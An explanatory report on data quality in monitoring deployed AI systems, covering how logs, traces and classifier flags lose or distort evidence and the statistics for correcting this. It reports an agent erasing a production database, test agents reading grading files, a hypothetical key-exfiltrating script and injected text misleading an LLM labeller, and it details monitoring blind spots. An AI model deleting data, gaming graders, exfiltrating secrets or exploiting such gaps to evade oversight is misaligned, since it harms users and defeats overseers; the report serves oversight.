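# Data quality in AI monitoring: completeness, lineage, timeliness and recorded limitations

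## What AI monitoring records are and how they fail

Post-deployment monitoring measures an AI system once it is in use. It includes continuous automated tracking, occasional evaluations and the collection of complaints. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it about this broadly for the US standards agency NIST. Companies and regulators use it to find out whether a system is harming anyone or getting worse, and whether its safeguards work.

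Almost nobody who answers questions about an AI system's behavior watches the system directly. A company whose product handles thousands of sessions a day sees records of those sessions, and mostly just counts of the records. Monitoring evidence consists of the records and the claims people draw from them.

"Data quality" here means the quality of data about an AI system in operation. The term usually refers to training data and to problems such as mislabelled images, missing populations and samples poisoned by an attacker. A model with excellent training data can run for a month with a logging service that broke in the first week. But flaws in training data can also affect monitoring. In *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial sensors and similar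 equipment, and found that many monitors judge new data by comparing it with a baseline from training. If a sensor was already drifting when it supplied that baseline, the monitor treats the drifted readings as normal and raises no alert. They inferred this pattern from several studies, none of which traced the whole sequence.

### The main kinds of record

Input and output logs hold what users sent and what the system returned, usually with a time, an account and a model version. For a plain chatbot, these logs cover most of what happened. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and editing files, so much of its work happens between the input and the output. A trace records that work by linking the steps of one task from start to finish, including model calls, tool calls and results. Tracing software typically assembles the trace from spans. Each span covers one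 operation and, according to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), has a start time, an end time, a link to the operation that triggered it and some descriptive tags. Agents' own software often keeps a similar log, called the trajectory. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sequence of triples, each made up of a reasoning step, an action and whatever came back. Some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, which leaves a list of actions with no stated reasons.

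Classifier flags and human labels are judgements about this raw material. A classifier is an automated detector, often itself a language model, that marks messages or actions as suspect. A human label is a reviewer's verdict. Reviewers normally label only a small sample, because people read slowly. Organisations tend to treat careful labels as ground truth, the best available account of what happened, and check their flags against it. In deployment, ground truth may arrive late or not at all. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) build this difficulty into their account of auditing from the start in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

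Users can see only what the product did to them, but their reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a detector for. An incident file is the timeline, log extracts, correspondence and findings that an organisation puts together after something has gone wrong. It draws on all the other records, so information missing from the trace is usually missing from the file too.

### From an event to a claim

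Suppose a company sells an agent that organises documents. On a Tuesday, a customer asks it to clear duplicates out of a shared folder, and it deletes a contract that had no duplicate. (A coding agent did more damage in April 2026, when it erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.) The following Monday, a manager reads "Destructive actions last week: 0" on a dashboard. Any of the eight steps between the deletion and the manager's conclusion could have produced that zero.

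Monitoring can only record events in the systems it covers. If the company logs only its web application and this customer used the desktop version, no later step can recover a record of the deletion.

The next stage is capture. *AgentLoupe* (2026) notes that tools that record an agent from inside its own software see only the events that the software exposes, such as prompts, responses and declared tool calls. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a helper script which reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The trajectory contains one command, but none of the files or hosts that the script touched. An agent that wrote and ran its own clean-up script would leave the same kind of trace, with the script's name but no mention of the contract.

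The record then travels to the company's servers. Software generally queues records and sends them in batches, and if the queue fills faster than it empties, records are lost. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*, part of the documentation for an open-source analytics suite, suggests a queue size of 4,096 to 8,192 in production, compared with 2,048 in development, and tells operators to watch the number of dropped spans and logs. These losses may not be spread evenly, because queues overflow during bursts of activity, such as when an agent deletes files in a loop.

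Storage can fail slowly. The company might delete traces after 30 days and hear from the customer on day 40. An upgrade might also change what a field means halfway through the month. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), from the UK's Government Data Quality Hub, lists system changes that cause inconsistencies among the typical problems of this stage, and warns of changes to data after archiving.

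Someone must then join the deletion to other data, above all to the request behind it. Suppose the customer had given the agent two jobs that afternoon, clearing duplicates and preparing a report. The deletion could belong to either. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if no recorded field ties an action to the authority under which the agent took it, the same records fit more than one assignment of actions to jobs. (Their printed example fails to show this, because its two assignments group the six actions identically, but the proof does not depend on it.) Without such a field, matching by time is a guess. Session identifiers help less than one would expect, because one job can spread over several sessions when the agent retries a step or hands part of the work to another agent.

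Labelling interprets a recorded event, so "file deleted" becomes "file wrongly deleted" or "duplicate removed". Bühler and colleagues point out that when a language model does the labelling, its labels can vary from run to run, it may miss details, and text inside a tool's output can mislead it. For example, a document in that shared folder containing the words "the owner has approved all deletions" might mislead the model.

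Duplicate records can make incidents hard to count. If an agent tries a deletion three times, the log may hold three records of one loss, but a crude rule for removing repeats may merge three separate losses into one. The Data Quality Hub gives the example of a school with 500 current and former pupils but 501 student records, because Fred Smith also appears as Freddy. A count also needs a denominator, the total amount of activity, because one wrongful deletion in fifty sessions is a far higher rate than one in fifty thousand.

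Finally, a person interprets the number. Ordinary cloud software treats a service as healthy if it returns the success code HTTP 200. *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that this code is not evidence that an agent behaved correctly. In the case of the lost contract, for example, the deletion succeeded. Timing also makes interpretation harder, because an out-of-date memory that an agent picks up at step 3 may cause no visible failure until step 18. Even direct tests of results can mislead. Bühler and colleagues ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks and recorded their operating-system activity. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading.

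### The terms for data quality

Several vocabularies describe what can be wrong with a set of records. The most general is the international standard ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008), which lists 15 characteristics of data and was reviewed and confirmed in 2025. *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, extends the list to 19. Monitoring needs six terms, not all of which come directly from these lists. ISO's list has no separate entry for coverage. The closest term is "quantity", one of the guide's four additions, which concerns whether the amount and reach of the data suffice for the purpose. The guide also places lineage under traceability, but for monitoring it is useful to separate a record's history from anyone's ability to follow it.

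The figures in the table continue the invented example.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the deleted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the relevant activity that the organisation has set its monitoring up to observe | The company monitors its web application, which handles 8,000 of 10,000 daily sessions: 80% |
| Completeness | The share of the records and fields that should exist, given the coverage, that do exist | 7,600 of the 8,000 expected traces are in the store: 95% |
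| Accuracy | How closely a record, label or flag matches what happened | The trace has the right file and time; the label "duplicate removed" is wrong |
| Timeliness | The delay between an event and the moment someone can use its record for a decision | Deletion at 14:02 on Tuesday, searchable trace at 09:02 on Wednesday: 19 hours |
| Lineage | The recorded history of a piece of data: its source, and every system and version that changed it | The agent's software wrote the trace, a privacy filter removed names, version 7 of a classifier added a flag |
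| Traceability | The ability to follow lineage back from a finding to its sources, and forward from a fault to everything it affected | An analyst can get from the dashboard's number to the trace, and from a bug in the filter to every number it altered |

Coverage and completeness are the easiest to confuse, and confusing them makes the monitoring look better than it is. The company in the table can truthfully report that its traces are 95% complete, yet only 7,600 of its 10,000 sessions left a trace. Most of the missing 24% are sessions that nobody planned to record. These sessions are a blind spot, meaning activity or a type of failure that the existing monitoring would not reveal. The company could trace every session and still have a blind spot if it had no detector for wrongful deletion.

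The other qualities are just as independent of one another, and Gregório and Duncan treat each dimension as one to assess separately. A log that reaches the analysts once a night may be complete but arrive too late to stop an agent that is halfway through a folder. Records of the web application may be accurate but not cover the desktop version. A field can also be nearly complete and still contain errors. In another of the Data Quality Hub's school examples, 294 of 300 parents supply an emergency telephone number, which makes the field 98% complete, but some of the numbers may be wrong. Perfect lineage would not prevent this, because it establishes only where a value came from and what happened to it afterwards, and the source itself may be faulty.

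Improving one aspect of data quality sometimes worsens another. When Britain's Office for National Statistics began publishing monthly estimates of GDP in 2018, it accepted less accuracy in return for speed. Every Monday morning, a safety team similarly has to choose between counting the previous week's incidents immediately and waiting for the traces and labels that haven't arrived yet.

### Why a loss of data is hard to notice

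A dashboard may show zero wrongful deletions because none occurred, or because some occurred but their records never arrived. The expected count is the number of real events multiplied by the share whose records reach the dashboard, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

Whoever sets up an alarm chooses what it does when data stops arriving. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings for Amazon's monitoring service. If an alarm needs three bad readings to go off and the last five readings it checks are all missing, it goes off, keeps its previous state, reports insufficient data (the default), or shows OK, depending on the setting.

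AWS recommends that an alarm show OK when data is missing if its metric produces a reading only when an error occurs. Errors are rare, so an alarm that treated missing data as a problem would go off constantly. Wrongful deletions, dangerous outputs and blocked attacks are all metrics of this kind. But with this setting, the alarm also shows OK when the data feed has failed, so a team could miss the events it most wants to know about. Grafana's *No-data and error handling*, a guide to a widely used dashboard tool, lists this as a common mistake and warns against treating missing data as normal unless the gaps are certainly harmless.

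A stricter missing-data setting does not always help. *No data state*, from another monitoring vendor, Coralogix, describes an alert set to go off at more than three log entries in ten minutes. If no entries arrive, the alert stays at OK whichever missing-data option the user picks, because zero is below the threshold, unless the alert tracks each source separately. In Amazon's service, one alarm can follow many series, such as one for each product, and if a single series vanishes from the query's results, that series moves to OK regardless of the setting. The service attaches a note that no data came back, but this helps only if someone reads it.

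Single records have the same ambiguity. Mishra and Sharad observe that when an action carries no mark of a user's delegated authority, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent acted without that authority or the mark was lost.

Showing the number of sessions beside the number of deletions removes some of the doubt about a zero count. If the dashboard shows zero deletions and zero sessions on a working day, something has obviously broken. But the session count can reveal failures only in the part of the pipeline that both counters share. If the classifier that flags deletions crashes while the logs keep flowing, the manager sees 8,000 sessions and no destructive actions, which looks the same as a week with no deletions.

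## What can be inferred from incomplete and inaccurate records

A manager who reads a count of problems on a dashboard wants to know how many actually occurred. Statisticians have long faced the same question with patients who drop out of drug trials, households that never return a survey and animals that go uncaught in population studies. Their methods apply to AI monitoring with little change. The arithmetic is easy, but every method needs an assumption about something the records cannot show.

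Suppose the company with the document agent has since extended its monitoring to the desktop version. Its billing system shows 1,000,000 sessions for the quarter. The trace store has traces for 980,000 of them and is missing the other 20,000. The company has confirmed 49 wrongful deletions in the traces it has.

### Why the missing records are missing

Most statisticians sort missing data into three types, according to what makes a record more or less likely to be missing. This scheme grew out of a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

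Data are *missing completely at random* if every record has the same chance of being lost, whatever it contains. Losses from a server that crashes at times unrelated to traffic would come close to this. The surviving traces are then a fair sample, so the company can estimate the total number of wrongful deletions by dividing the 49 it found by 0.98, the share of traces that survived, which gives 50.

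Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance of loss varies but depends only on things the company can still see. Suppose billing records show which version of the product each session used. The desktop version lost 18,000 of its 100,000 traces, and the web version lost 2,000 of its 900,000. If 41 of the 49 deletions happened on the desktop version, the company should scale up the count for each version separately. That gives 50 deletions on the desktop version and 8 on the web, for a total of 58. The result holds only if, within each version, sessions with a wrongful deletion were no more likely than others to lose their traces.

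Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of loss depends on the missing content itself. For example, a queue may overflow and lose traces when an agent deletes files in a loop. If 51 of 100 wrongful deletions lost their traces this way, the company would hold about 980,000 traces and 49 confirmed problems, the same as if there had been 50 wrongful deletions.

This last type does the most harm, because the behaviour the company wants to count destroys its own evidence. Suppose the agent gets worse and makes 200 wrongful deletions in the next quarter, and its longer loops now erase the traces of 80% of them. The dashboard shows 40, down from 49, although the number of wrongful deletions has doubled.

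The surviving records cannot show which type of missingness applies. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's missing-at-random condition is untestable, and that before 1976 researchers commonly assumed complete randomness. Monitoring logs are observational data, gathered by passively watching a population, and the econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers even the weaker missing-at-random condition rarely credible for such data.

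Statisticians have also disagreed about what "missing at random" means. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) recounts an exchange between Heitjan and Diggle about a data set with no gaps. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random, because his definition concerned only the data in hand. Diggle disagreed, because his definition concerned every data set that the process might have produced, and the chance of observing a value depended on the value. A company deciding whether to trust its logger next quarter needs Diggle's definition, because a quarter without lost traces is no evidence that the logger would survive a deletion loop.

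### Bounds that assume nothing about the gap

The company can also decline to guess. Let N be the number of sessions, n the number with a record, and k the number of confirmed problems among the recorded sessions. Assume for now that the company finds every problem in a recorded session and confirms none wrongly. The true rate r is the number of sessions with a problem, divided by N. That number is k plus however many problems occurred in the N − n unrecorded sessions, which could be none of them or all of them. So:

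k/N ≤ r ≤ (k + N − n)/N

Manski derives the same result from probabilities. The overall rate equals the rate among recorded sessions times the recorded share, plus the rate among unrecorded sessions times the missing share. Only the rate among unrecorded sessions is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds on the overall rate, which therefore differ by the missing share, (N − n)/N.

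For the company, the lower bound is 49/1,000,000, or 0.0049%. The upper bound is 20,049/1,000,000, or about 2.0%, roughly 400 times as high. The range is this wide even though the store is 98% complete, because the missing 2% is far larger than the share of sessions with the problem, which is one in 20,000. For the upper bound to be no more than twice the lower, the company could lose at most 49 traces in a million.

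More traffic would not narrow the bounds if the loss stayed at 2%, even with ten million sessions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses this difference between identification problems, which persist however large the sample, and sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The worst-case figure of 2.0% assumes that all 20,000 lost sessions contained a wrongful deletion, which nobody believes. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the survey statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski acknowledges that the bounds are wide but thinks researchers should accept this. His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. On this view, the 2.0% is a starting point, and anyone who reports a lower figure should explain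 what they assumed about the lost sessions. A range this wide can still settle some decisions, such as whether to repair the logger first.

Some assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that traces were lost at random. Manski combines bounds from groups that plausibly share the same rate. If they do share it, the true rate must lie within every group's bounds. Suppose the company assigns each session at random to one of two data centres, 500,000 to each. The first lost 19,500 traces and the second lost 500. If the second has 25 of the 49 confirmed problems, its upper bound is (25 + 500)/500,000, or about 0.1%. Random assignment makes it reasonable to expect the same rate in both centres, apart from chance, so the upper bound for the whole company falls from 2.0% to about 0.1%. The argument would be far weaker if the company instead sent European customers to one centre and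 American customers to the other.

The bounds fail if N is wrong. Here the billing system supplies N independently of the logger. If the company took N from the logger, N would also exclude the lost sessions, and the records would look complete. The bounds also fail if the company misjudges the recorded sessions. Missed problems can leave the true rate above the upper bound, and false confirmations can leave it below the lower bound.

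### Sampling the gap

A second source can quickly lower the upper bound. Suppose the model provider keeps its own copies of requests and responses. The company obtains the copies for a random sample of 300 of the 20,000 unrecorded sessions, and its reviewers find no wrongful deletion.

Suppose a company checks 300 unrecorded sessions, picked independently at random, and finds no problems. If u is the rate of problems among all unrecorded sessions, the chance of this result is (1 − u)^300. That chance is about 5% when u is 1%, and lower when u is higher, so the company can say with 95% confidence that u is at most about 1%. The general shortcut is called the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/m after m trials with no problems. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

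One percent of 20,000 sessions is 200, so the upper bound becomes (49 + 200)/1,000,000, or about 0.025%, which is 80 times lower than before. The bound is no longer certain, however, because a cap calculated this way can be too low up to one time in 20. Checking 3,000 sessions and finding no problems would cut the allowance for the gap to 20 sessions and the upper bound to about 0.007%. Checking more sessions than that would lower the bound only slightly, because the 49 known problems already account for most of it.

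In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies reasoning from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand to safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. If the true harm rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful answer, to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. Clean results are much weaker evidence when harm is rare. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which barely changes them.

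The rule of three depends on how the company chose the 300 sessions. If the provider keeps copies only of sessions that ended normally, the sample leaves out crashes and runaway loops, and a clean result doesn't cover them. The sessions must also be roughly independent, and 300 runs of one customer's nightly job are closer to one trial than to 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The paper adds that a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not necessarily mean that nothing happened.

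### Problems that the monitor missed

The example so far has assumed that the company finds every problem in the sessions it recorded, but no real monitor does. Capture-recapture estimates how many problems were missed. Ecologists devised the method to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

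The company's monitor found 49 problems. Users reported 20 problems from the same recorded sessions, and the monitor had found 14 of these, or 70%. If it found 70% of all problems, the total is 49 / 0.7 = 70. The two lists together contain 55 different problems, so about 15 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. Its standard error is about 8, and totals from about 55 to 85 are compatible with the counts.

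The check on the unrecorded sessions would also be weaker if the company had run its monitor over the 300 recovered sessions instead of having reviewers read them. A monitor that misses 30% of problems is more likely to find none, so the cap on the problem rate in the unrecorded sessions rises from 3/300, or 1%, to 3/(300 × 0.7), or 1.4%. That allows up to 286 problems among those sessions. Adding the 70 in the recorded sessions gives an upper bound of about 0.036% for all sessions.

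The estimate of 70 assumes that the two sources are independent, so users are equally likely to report a problem whether or not the monitor caught it. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) measures departures from independence with φ, a ratio that equals 1 when the sources are independent. The ratio is the chance that the second source catches a problem the first source caught, divided by the chance that it catches one the first source missed.

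The estimated total number of problems rises with φ. Users reported 14 of the 49 problems that the monitor found, or two-sevenths, so they must have reported two-sevenths divided by φ of the problems it missed. They reported 6 of those, so the monitor missed 21φ problems and the total is 49 + 21φ. That is about 60 at φ = 0.5, 70 at φ = 1, 91 at φ = 2 and 112 at φ = 3.

Values above 1 are probably the usual case in monitoring, because both sources are more likely to pick up severe problems. An agent that deletes a folder of contracts sets off the detector and prompts a customer complaint, while one lost draft may do neither. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes a similar pattern in cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital discharge records both tend to pick up the more severe cases. When the value is above 1, the estimate of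 70 is too low. Dependence can also be negative. If the monitor alerts support staff, who restore the file before the customer notices, users will mostly report what the monitor missed, and the estimate will be too high.

The company cannot calculate φ from its two lists because they give only three counts and there are four unknowns. The counts are 35 problems that only the monitor found, 6 that only users reported, and 14 on both lists. The unknowns are the total number of problems, the monitor's catch rate, and the users' reporting rates for problems that the monitor caught and for those it missed. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes two ways to handle this. Analysts can report how the answer changes over a plausible range of dependence, so the company might give a total of 70 to 112 instead of a single number. Or they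 can make the second source a random sample of the whole population, which is independent of the first source by design. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls such a sample an anchor stream.

Finding rare problems with a plain random sample takes a lot of reviewing. With 70 problems in 980,000 sessions, reviewers would read about 14,000 sessions for each problem they found. Pinterest faces the same difficulty when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample that favours items with high risk scores. Each sampled item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. Because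 low-scoring items still have some chance of selection, the scores do not bias the estimate, but they do affect its precision. If the scores miss some type of violation, a few heavily weighted items can change the estimate substantially.

The estimate also depends on matching reports correctly. If the company failed to recognise that two user reports described problems its monitor had also found, the overlap would drop from 14 to 12 and the estimate would rise to 82. The method cannot estimate how many problems neither source is able to detect, such as an agent quietly copying contracts to an outside server.

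Related statistical methods deal with types of failure that nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests methods of this kind on records of AI agents at work, where the true probability of an unseen failure started at about 15% and declined slowly to below 10%. These figures depend on a fixed list of failure types and on a language model to recognise the failures, so they would omit any failure that the model could not recognise.

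### Correcting for wrong flags

The 49 problems were confirmed ones. At high volume an organisation often has only raw flags, some of them wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Write Se and Sp for these, r for the true rate of problems and p for the share of sessions with a flag. Flags come from real problems that the detector caught and from harmless sessions that it flagged by mistake:

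p = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.5% of sessions, or 5,000 in a million. The table gives the result for different specificities.

| Specificity | False flags per million sessions | Corrected rate of problems |
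|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | about 2,000 | 0.38% |
| 99.7% | about 3,000 | 0.25% |
| 99.6% | about 4,000 | 0.13% |
| 99.5% | 5,000, which is all of them | 0 |
| 99.4% | about 6,000, more than the total | below zero, which is impossible |

When problems are rare, the estimated rate depends much more on the labeller's specificity than on its sensitivity. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity can change the estimate from 0.13% to zero. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are false. Their team therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false flags. It normally publishes uncorrected figures, but corrects them for labelling errors once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

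To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence, the company's reviewers would have to label about 69,000 harmless sessions. Published tests are often far smaller. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial text-safety service and found no false flags in three categories, each with 115 to 118 harmless English cases. A sample of that size cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of real messages were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct. For one data set, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three labels to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

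Since 2025 several papers have applied the correction to language models that judge the answers of other models. The judge's raw score is biased in the same way as a count of flags. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and build a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that size is useful for a model's test score but far too wide for a problem that occurs in one session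 in a thousand. Under their formula, when problems are rare, nearly all the uncertainty from calibration comes from specificity, so reviewers should spend most of their time labelling harmless cases.

How much the correction matters depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. With those figures, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

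Correcting for a detector's errors fails when its error rates in use differ from those in the calibration set. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detectors' thresholds gave a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark text. On control pages from the web population under study, one detector's false-positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. A company that took its detector's specificity from a vendor's benchmark could make an error this large and see no sign of it in its own data.

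The correction can also fail when the model being judged changes. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A company could then calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for other models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition and found that it can fail badly. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and a small value magnifies every error in the inputs. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Reusing one model's calibration for the other could reverse a comparison, making the better model appear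 worse with statistical confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction gave less accurate results than the raw scores.

Fiedler had better results with a method that starts from people's labels for each model and uses the judge only to reduce the noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favoured estimators of this kind for their efficiency. They require a new set of labels for every model. For monitoring, the extra labelling seems worthwhile whenever the company changes the model behind its product, because the old calibration was based on a model that is no longer in use.

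Correcting for a detector's error rates is impossible if the detector never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used scripted test conversations to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated gate meant to stop faulty versions flagged none of 100 conversations, in which people then confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a sensitivity (Se) of zero and, because there were no false flags, a specificity (Sp) of one, Se + Sp − 1 is zero and the correction formula divides by zero. The gate missed the defects because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. It never used the grades or notes from the language model that graded the agent, which in a later set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125.

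### Incidents that have not arrived yet

When some records arrive late, a company can estimate the final number of incidents for a month as c/F, where c is the number known so far and F is the share usually reported by this point. If the company knows of 12 incidents and 60% are usually reported by this date, it should expect 12/0.6 = 20 in total, including eight not yet reported. Chance alone gives the estimate of 20 a standard error of about 4. Epidemiologists and insurers call this technique nowcasting, and *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) cites a 1994 paper by Lawless for the case of events that have occurred but have not yet been reported.

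To calculate F, the company needs to know when each incident happened and when it first appeared in the company's files. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) obtained the second date for a database of armed conflict by saving weekly copies for almost a year and noting the first copy in which each event appeared. A company can do the same with its incident list. It should calculate F only from months old enough for the late reports to have arrived. Recent months contain only the quick reports, so including them makes delays look shorter than they are and the estimate too low.

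The correction assumes that reports still arrive at their old pace. If the support team is short of staff and only 40% of incidents have arrived, the estimate from the 12 known incidents should be 30. Delays also differ greatly between kinds of incident. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting to the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports. The mean delay was 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. After discarding records with impossible or extreme delays, typically 8–13% of the total, they adjusted the latest six months of the vehicle series and the latest four of the deepfake series. Nowcasting counts only incidents that someone will eventually report, so it does not correct for under-reporting.

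Abraham and colleagues also assume that delay is unrelated to severity. A company should check this before relying on it, because reports of serious incidents may spend weeks in legal review. Suppose that 2 of the 12 known incidents are serious, and that only a quarter of serious incidents have been reported by this date, compared with five-sixths of minor ones. The true totals are then 8 serious and 12 minor. The overall estimate of 20 is still right, but applying the usual 60% to the serious incidents alone would give an estimate of about 3 instead of 8.

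## How records are made traceable and checked for loss

Every statistical correction for missing, late or wrong records needs facts about the records, such as how many sessions took place, which classifier version scored them and when each record arrived. An organisation has these facts only if its engineers designed its systems to keep them. Much of that design concerns lineage, and the rest consists of checks for lost or altered records.

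### Standards for recording lineage

The most general standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. At the company with the document agent, a session's trace, the flag on that trace and the weekly total on the dashboard are all entities. Scoring is an activity that used the trace and produced the flag, and the classifier is the agent. An analyst can follow these relations back from the total to the session. PROV also has a relation for delegation, so the company could record that its AI agent deleted a file on behalf of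 a particular customer.

Something that changes needs more than one entity in the lineage record. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as potentially different entities. By the same reasoning, a model that its provider updates without renaming should become a new entity at each update. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model between March and June, the lineage will link flags from both months to one model, although two models produced the flagged behaviour.

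PROV provides a vocabulary for describing provenance, but it cannot guarantee that statements written in it are true. It also does not specify how to establish that one thing derives from another. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it. The painting session used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint.

OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting this kind of history automatically from data pipelines. In OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a job is a defined piece of work, a run is one execution of the job, and datasets are the tables or folders that the job reads and writes. A run normally sends one event when it starts and another when it finishes, and these events can list its inputs and outputs. Optional fields called facets hold details such as the code version and the number of rows. A server builds a graph from these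 events alone, so a job that sends none is missing from the graph, along with any table that only that job uses.

The lineage graph can also show false links. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that reads a table of customers and a table of orders, and independently writes a summary of each. Software that treats every input as a source of every output will draw four links, two of them false. An analyst tracing a fault in the orders table would also suspect the customer summary. The facet avoids this because it can list the sources of each output separately.

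OpenLineage usually works with whole tables, so it can show which tables fed a weekly total but not which sessions. Following a single session requires a tracing system such as the open-source OpenTelemetry. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span has its own ID and a trace ID shared across the request. Every span except the top one also has the ID of its parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that when one service calls another, it passes on the trace ID and its own span ID, and the second service records its span as a child of the caller's span. Queued work that starts later may have a separate trace, which an optional link can connect to the original.

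These identifiers reveal some losses. If a span disappears from the middle of a trace, its children still record its identifier as their parent's, so an analyst can see the gap. If a span with no children disappears, no other span points to it. A tool call that deletes a file is often a span of this kind, so the trace of the deleted contract could be missing its most important step without showing a gap.

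The field names for AI are less settled than the identifiers. CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, declared the project ready for widespread production use in *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). But its conventions for generative AI, which standardise the names of fields such as the model and the number of tokens, still had "Development" status that month. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timeline for stabilising them. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they had no official release by 21 August.

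Groves (2026) warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that if an application sends a field under one name and the dashboard looks for another, the dashboard wrongly shows zero and raises no error. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, informally ranked the libraries that produce traces as of May 2026, and reported that Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own and that Spring AI sent numbers as text. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, so a dashboard that counted tool-call spans would have left them out.

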